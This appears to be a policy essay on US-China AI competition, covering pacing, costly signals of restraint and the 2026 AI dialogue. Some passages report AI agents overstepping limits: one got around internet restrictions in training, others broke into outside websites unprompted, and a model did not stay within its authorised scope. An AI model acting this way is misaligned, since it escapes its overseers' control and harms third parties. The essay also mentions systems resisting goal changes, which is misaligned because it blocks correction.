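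This is a good argument against panicking over a few months' delay, but it assumes that two equally good models differ only in how many copies each side can run. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan contrasted the $650 billion that four American companies planned to invest in one year with the roughly $53 billion that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over three. He said this gap would be decisive "if everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI". China may care more about using AI throughout its economy, where strengths other than compute matter.

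Parrack also questions whether pacing would slow the United States at all, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs and forced pauses. A laboratory that loses two months a year to stoppages makes no more progress in a year than one that works steadily at five-sixths of its speed. By Parrack's estimate, the steadier laboratory would need only about 70 per cent as much research compute. However, he gives no evidence that a slower laboratory would avoid the stoppages.

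### The pacing debate of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP. In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its best models more slowly. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

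The companies promised much less than a slowdown. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to placing independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to match this. Amodei's other two steps, industry coordination and international cooperation, depended on others.

Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, with none willing to slow down unless the others do too. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety concerns would delay his company's offering. AI stocks fell after Amodei's essay. Martin also cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 per cent of American GDP the following year, so a slowdown would affect much more than the companies.

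In February 2026, Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. This reasoning is close to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a team without a lead cannot be at all cautious and still win. The rule is understandable for one company, but if every company adopted it, nobody would pause in a close race, when the danger in the model is greatest.

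An American AI company's nearest competitor is usually another American company, so a seven-month national lead over China gives Anthropic or OpenAI little room to slow down on its own. Only the US government could deliberately use that lead to slow down, by limiting all the American companies at once.

The US government could have chosen restraint in AI development, as prominent people urged, but President Trump has refused to slow down. Rendall and colleagues quote his statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States will keep leading China. The Associated Press reported at the end of September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

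In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and it paused again in September after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access during training. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that Reuters reported had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Parrack writes that by late October the company had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

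These pauses are consistent with a leader fearing its own technology, since OpenAI stopped after accidents, regardless of what China was doing. They are weak evidence that OpenAI would slow down without an accident, and they provide very little evidence about the US government, which did not order them.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing. They quote the scholar Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with a stake in the resulting policies, and that neither the US nor China has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* likewise attributes the belief that the first to reach AGI wins everything largely to American policymakers and think tanks.

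If these scholars are right, the United States can be more cautious than the race models imply, because China is less likely to respond to an American slowdown by cutting corners. But the United States would still risk losing its lead, because a Chinese company that only wants to sell good products will catch up if its American competitors slow down enough.

Chinese leaders may also suspect that an American slowdown is meant to protect the American lead. Anthropic says the United States is most likely to succeed in engaging China on safety if it first defends its compute advantage, including through tighter export controls. Parrack and ChinaTalk both try to persuade Americans that slowing down is compatible with staying ahead. Their arguments may reassure Washington, but they give Beijing reason to be suspicious. This suspicion would make it harder for the two governments to agree on limits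 in the AI dialogue they announced in September.

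## Can a leader convince its rivals that it will not exploit its lead?

Even if Beijing believed that an American slowdown was sincere, it would still have to consider what the United States would do once it was far ahead. This is the commitment problem again, except that the side that will grow stronger is already the stronger one. Patell and Guest ask what could make an American promise of restraint believable. They argue that the promise would serve America's own interests. A preventive war would badly harm the United States even if it won, so it may be worth giving up the option of destroying a rival to make that war less likely.

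### Why the promise is hard to believe

A promise the leader makes today has to bind it later, when it is much stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If the United States agreed to forfeit $500 billion for breaking its word, the penalty would be very large now but might be trivial once AI had multiplied the country's economy several times over. Past good behaviour is also a doubtful guide, because other countries could still punish the United States for bad behaviour when it had less power.

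The leader's aims may also change before anyone can test the promise. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem, because game theorists use "type" to mean the characteristics of a player that others cannot observe. Voters may choose a more aggressive president, or the same president may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Governments have withdrawn from much smaller commitments, as the United States did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

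### Four kinds of costly signal

A government can make its words more credible by accepting losses, or the risk of losses, to back them. Patell and Guest classify these losses using a scheme by the political scientist Kai Quek, based on when the government incurs them and whether its later conduct changes their size.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Usual example | Could it stop an aggressive leader? |
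|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise | Yes, if the penalty is large enough |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Mobilising troops | No |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Maintaining a base abroad | No |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it can recover the payment | Building bomb shelters | Yes, if the payment is large enough |

Most of these examples come from research on threats. Bomb shelters, for instance, reduce the harm a country would suffer in a war, so building them suggests that it is willing to fight. A leader that wanted to signal restraint would instead need to make a payment that it would recover by keeping the peace.

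Patell and Guest test the four signals in a game with three steps:

1. The leader knows whether it is restrained (θ = 0) or aggressive (θ = 1), but the rival knows only how likely each is. The leader chooses a signal with a cost of m.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does, each side loses c and the game ends.
3. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth θV_D to the leader, before any cost of the signal, and the rival loses V_B, which is larger than c. If the leader holds back, neither side gains or loses anything, apart from whatever the signal costs.

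Suppose that war would cost each side 10, and that domination would be worth 50 to an aggressive leader and cost its rival 100. A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to signal restraint and avoid the war. An aggressive leader would accept up to 60, because it would avoid the war and also gain 50 from domination. Both kinds of leader would therefore send a signal that costs 8, but only the aggressive one would send a signal that costs 30. An aggressive leader would accept any cost that a restrained one would, so neither sunk costs nor installment costs can reassure the rival.

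A penalty that the leader pays only if it exploits its advantage works differently. With a penalty of 30, an aggressive leader still gains 20 from domination, so it will make the promise, wait, and break it. It has nothing to gain once the penalty reaches 50. The general condition is

V_D ≤ m

A restrained leader loses nothing by accepting even an enormous penalty for breaking its promise, because it expects to keep it. Both kinds of leader make the promise, so the rival still doesn't know which kind it faces, but it no longer needs to know. A reducible cost has to meet the same condition.

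The promise does reveal the leader's type in one case. An aggressive leader may worry that if it leaves its advantage unused, the rival will catch up and threaten it. If it considers that outcome at least as bad as war, and the penalty is 60 or more, it would rather fight immediately than make the promise. The rival then learns the leader's type from its refusal, but the war that the promise was supposed to prevent happens anyway.

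### How much doubt a rival can tolerate

Let p be the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. If the rival waits, it expects to lose p × V_B, while war costs it c. It therefore holds back only while

p ≤ c / V_B

With the same numbers, the limit is 10 per cent (10/100). If the chance of such a change were 3 per cent a year, the cumulative chance would pass the rival's limit in the fourth year, so a promise good enough for a short race might not be enough for a long one.

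This condition assumes that a leader that turned aggressive would exploit its advantage despite its promise. In the example, however, a penalty of 50 would stop the aggressive leader even if it had only just become aggressive. The condition matters when the penalty is too small, or when new leaders value domination more than expected. If they valued it at 80, a penalty of 50 would not stop them.

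The limit also depends on the kind of attack the rival is considering. If the rival would lose 90 in a nuclear war, it should tolerate a 90 per cent chance of aggression before starting one. If it would lose only 1 through covert sabotage that was certain to work, it should tolerate no more than a 1 per cent chance. If the sabotage worked half the time, the limit would be 2 per cent. Assurances strong enough to prevent a war may therefore do little to prevent sabotage.

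Patell and Guest are more optimistic about realistic cases, because a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States will get one. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will get it. The chance that the United States will be able to dominate China is then 30 per cent. The risk of domination stays within the 10 per cent limit as long as China thinks there is no more than a one-in-three chance that the United States would want to dominate it. If China also expected to catch up eventually, the United States would have to keep its promise only until then.

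### What the United States could do

Restraint reassures a rival only if the rival can see it. Some Soviet officials, for example, did not believe that the United States had given up biological weapons, although it had. Patell and Guest think that none of their measures would be enough alone to convince a rival, but that several together might be.

#### Diplomacy and public promises

Regular talks show a rival what American officials care about and give it fresh evidence of whether American aims have changed. Officials can also emphasise benefits that China would share, such as new treatments for disease. But an aggressive government would offer the same private assurances as a restrained one. Because a rival cannot observe intentions directly, it can check only whether officials' words are consistent over time and match what their government does.

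A public promise adds the risk of embarrassment if the leader breaks it. Takei concluded from a survey experiment, which Patell and Guest cite, that this risk can make assurances credible. The effect may be much weaker here, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a country with a decisive advantage might not mind that.

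Patell and Guest also cite *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, a 2021 article by the political scientists Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, for the point that a reputation for restraint makes a state's reassurances more credible. A state that makes threats also needs credible assurances, because its target has little reason to give in if it expects to be harmed anyway. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow him. That history makes it harder for other governments to trust a similar bargain.

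The United States has a mixed reputation for restraint. It left the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes alone, but it bombed Iran in 2025 and 2026. Chinese leaders might think the earlier cases are a better guide to how Washington treats strong countries, but a decisive American advantage would make China weak.

#### Rules inside AI systems

A model specification is a document that sets out how a developer's AI should behave. The US government could get developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into these documents, so that American systems would refuse to help threaten another state's survival. But training does not reliably produce the behaviour a specification describes, and anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply train it to stop refusing.

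China would therefore have to verify that the American military was using the model that inspectors had examined. It would also have to rule out secret models, perhaps by tracking much of the computing power in the United States. Even a model that followed the rule might help build a successor that didn't, or invent a useful technology that someone later turned into a weapon.

A permanent rule would create another danger because, to make it last through many generations of AI, developers would have to build systems that resisted changes to their goals. Researchers usually want systems to accept such changes so that people can correct a system that has gone wrong. Special hardware might instead prevent a system from having certain capabilities, but it could take several years to develop.

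#### Limits on covert action and war

American law requires the president to tell the congressional intelligence committees about covert operations, normally before they begin. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only a small group of senior members, or wait and inform the committees "in a timely fashion". Patell and Guest suggest replacing that phrase with a fixed deadline. They also suggest informing the armed services and foreign affairs committees when a covert operation may amount to a use of force.

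They would also require the president to consult Congress before attacking another country. This requirement would need careful wording, because an AI-enabled first strike might take hours and involve no soldiers. A bill introduced in 2014 covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

Chinese officials could read such a law, but they could not tell whether the president was obeying it, because they could not attend the secret briefings. Even if the president did obey it, the law would not prevent an attack that Congress supported. New rules for secret AI weapons might even alarm China by suggesting that the United States would soon have them.

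#### Computing power in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps an agreement. If the United States deposited money, it could behave well until repayment and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest that it could instead keep many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely for as long as it kept the agreement. If it broke the agreement, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Unlike under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have something at stake from the start.

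The deposit would have to be worth as much as domination, and powerful AI might make any politically acceptable amount look small. Patell and Guest mention prized historical artefacts as a possible deposit, because AI would not make them more plentiful. Deposited chips would also become outdated within a few years, so the United States would have to keep replacing them. It might recover them by force, although it would have to attack the host and its rival at the same time, before the host could react.

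China could count chips abroad more easily than it could judge American intentions, but it would also need to know how many remained in the United States. It would have to trust the host country to punish a superpower, and the host would need to find out quickly whether an attack had happened and who was responsible. A small host might well decide that it had too little evidence to act.

#### Weapons that cannot strike first

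In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. A weapon might fire only after its sensors detected an attack, or switch off when it entered another country's airspace. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised use, but these restrain individual officers rather than the government that holds the codes.

Inspectors would have to confirm that the limits were real, that nobody could remove them, and that the United States was not building unrestricted weapons elsewhere. The restricted weapons would also have to make up a large part of the American arsenal. The United States could also fake an attack to unlock its own weapons, or an enemy could hide a real attack to keep them locked. A limit based on location is simpler, because the weapon only has to detect its own location.

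Patell and Guest also consider punishment that starts automatically, such as a switch that cuts the power to military data centres after a first strike. As a precedent, they cite the procedure for restoring UN sanctions in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, so even an automatic penalty may depend on who will enforce it. A rival would have to verify that the switch worked and covered all the important data centres, and the United States would need to be sure that nobody could trigger it with false evidence.

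Of all these measures, escrow and automatic punishment fit the model best, because they would take something valuable from a leader that broke its promise. They are also among the least likely to be adopted. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today, and they aren't sure that it should.

### Relying less on trust

Mazarr also thinks that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises to be enough. His plan, Resilient Equilibrium, starts with a pledge not to attack each other's AI projects and adds better intelligence on Chinese AI, continued American investment and, above all, resilience. Each side would keep enough ways to retaliate that the other could not expect to attack without being punished. He thinks this is closer to Cold War deterrence than MAIM is.

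In Patell and Guest's model, making the rival more resilient can help even if nobody's intentions change. If the rival stood to lose 40 rather than 100 from American domination, it could tolerate a 25 per cent chance of aggression instead of 10 per cent. If domination were worth only 20 to an aggressive leader, a penalty of 20 would be enough to deter it. Mazarr wants both countries to feel secure, but most of the steps he describes would protect the United States rather than its rival.

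He also expects AI to advance gradually, which would make promises easier to test. In Patell and Guest's scenario, the leader makes one final choice after it has gained overwhelming power. If power came in many small steps, the rival could watch how the leader used each one and respond before the next. Abuse of a modest advantage would be a useful warning, though restraint at that stage would not prove much about how the leader would use a decisive advantage.

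The AGI Rideout strategy that Frelinger and Mueller propose requires even less trust, because it does not depend on China believing anything about American intentions. It would prepare the United States to avoid disaster however the race went, without trying to win the race or slow it down. But the strategy does little to reassure China. Chinese analysts might find it hard to tell whether a system designed to counter AI-enabled weapons could also support an attack. Frelinger and Mueller also want to preserve as many long-term options as possible for American decision-makers, whereas a binding promise works by removing them.

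### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington that month, President Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, the name Trump prefers. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Associated Press, 2026).

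Neither the US nor China promised anything about how it would use a lead in AI. The hotline for AI incidents could still prevent an accidental war. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who points out that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. OpenAI's agents had already broken into outside websites without being told to. But a message over the hotline would not prove that an attack was an accident, since a government that had attacked deliberately could say the same thing.

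The channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

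Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

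A Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, compares the new understanding with the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden to leave decisions about using nuclear weapons to humans. It adds that nobody has published rules for the new understanding or a way to check compliance. The rules might, for example, require a commander to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Human control would help prevent accidents, but it would not reassure a country that feared domination, because a human can order a first strike.

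Other American actions gave China less reason for confidence. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). After the meeting, Trump announced "joint guardrails" but again insisted that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times). A Chinese official who took that remark literally would have good reason to doubt American assurances.

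Kyle Chan, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead. He also thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If Chan is right about Trump, American interest in the dialogue may fade as China catches up.

The two governments scheduled another round of talks for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, had described a possible agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It included a shared definition of serious risk, and rules on which incidents a government must report, how soon, and what should happen if it doesn't. A consequence for failing to report would be the kind of small penalty that works in Patell and Guest's model, because it would fall only on a government that broke the rules. It is not yet clear whether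 the two sides have agreed on such a penalty.
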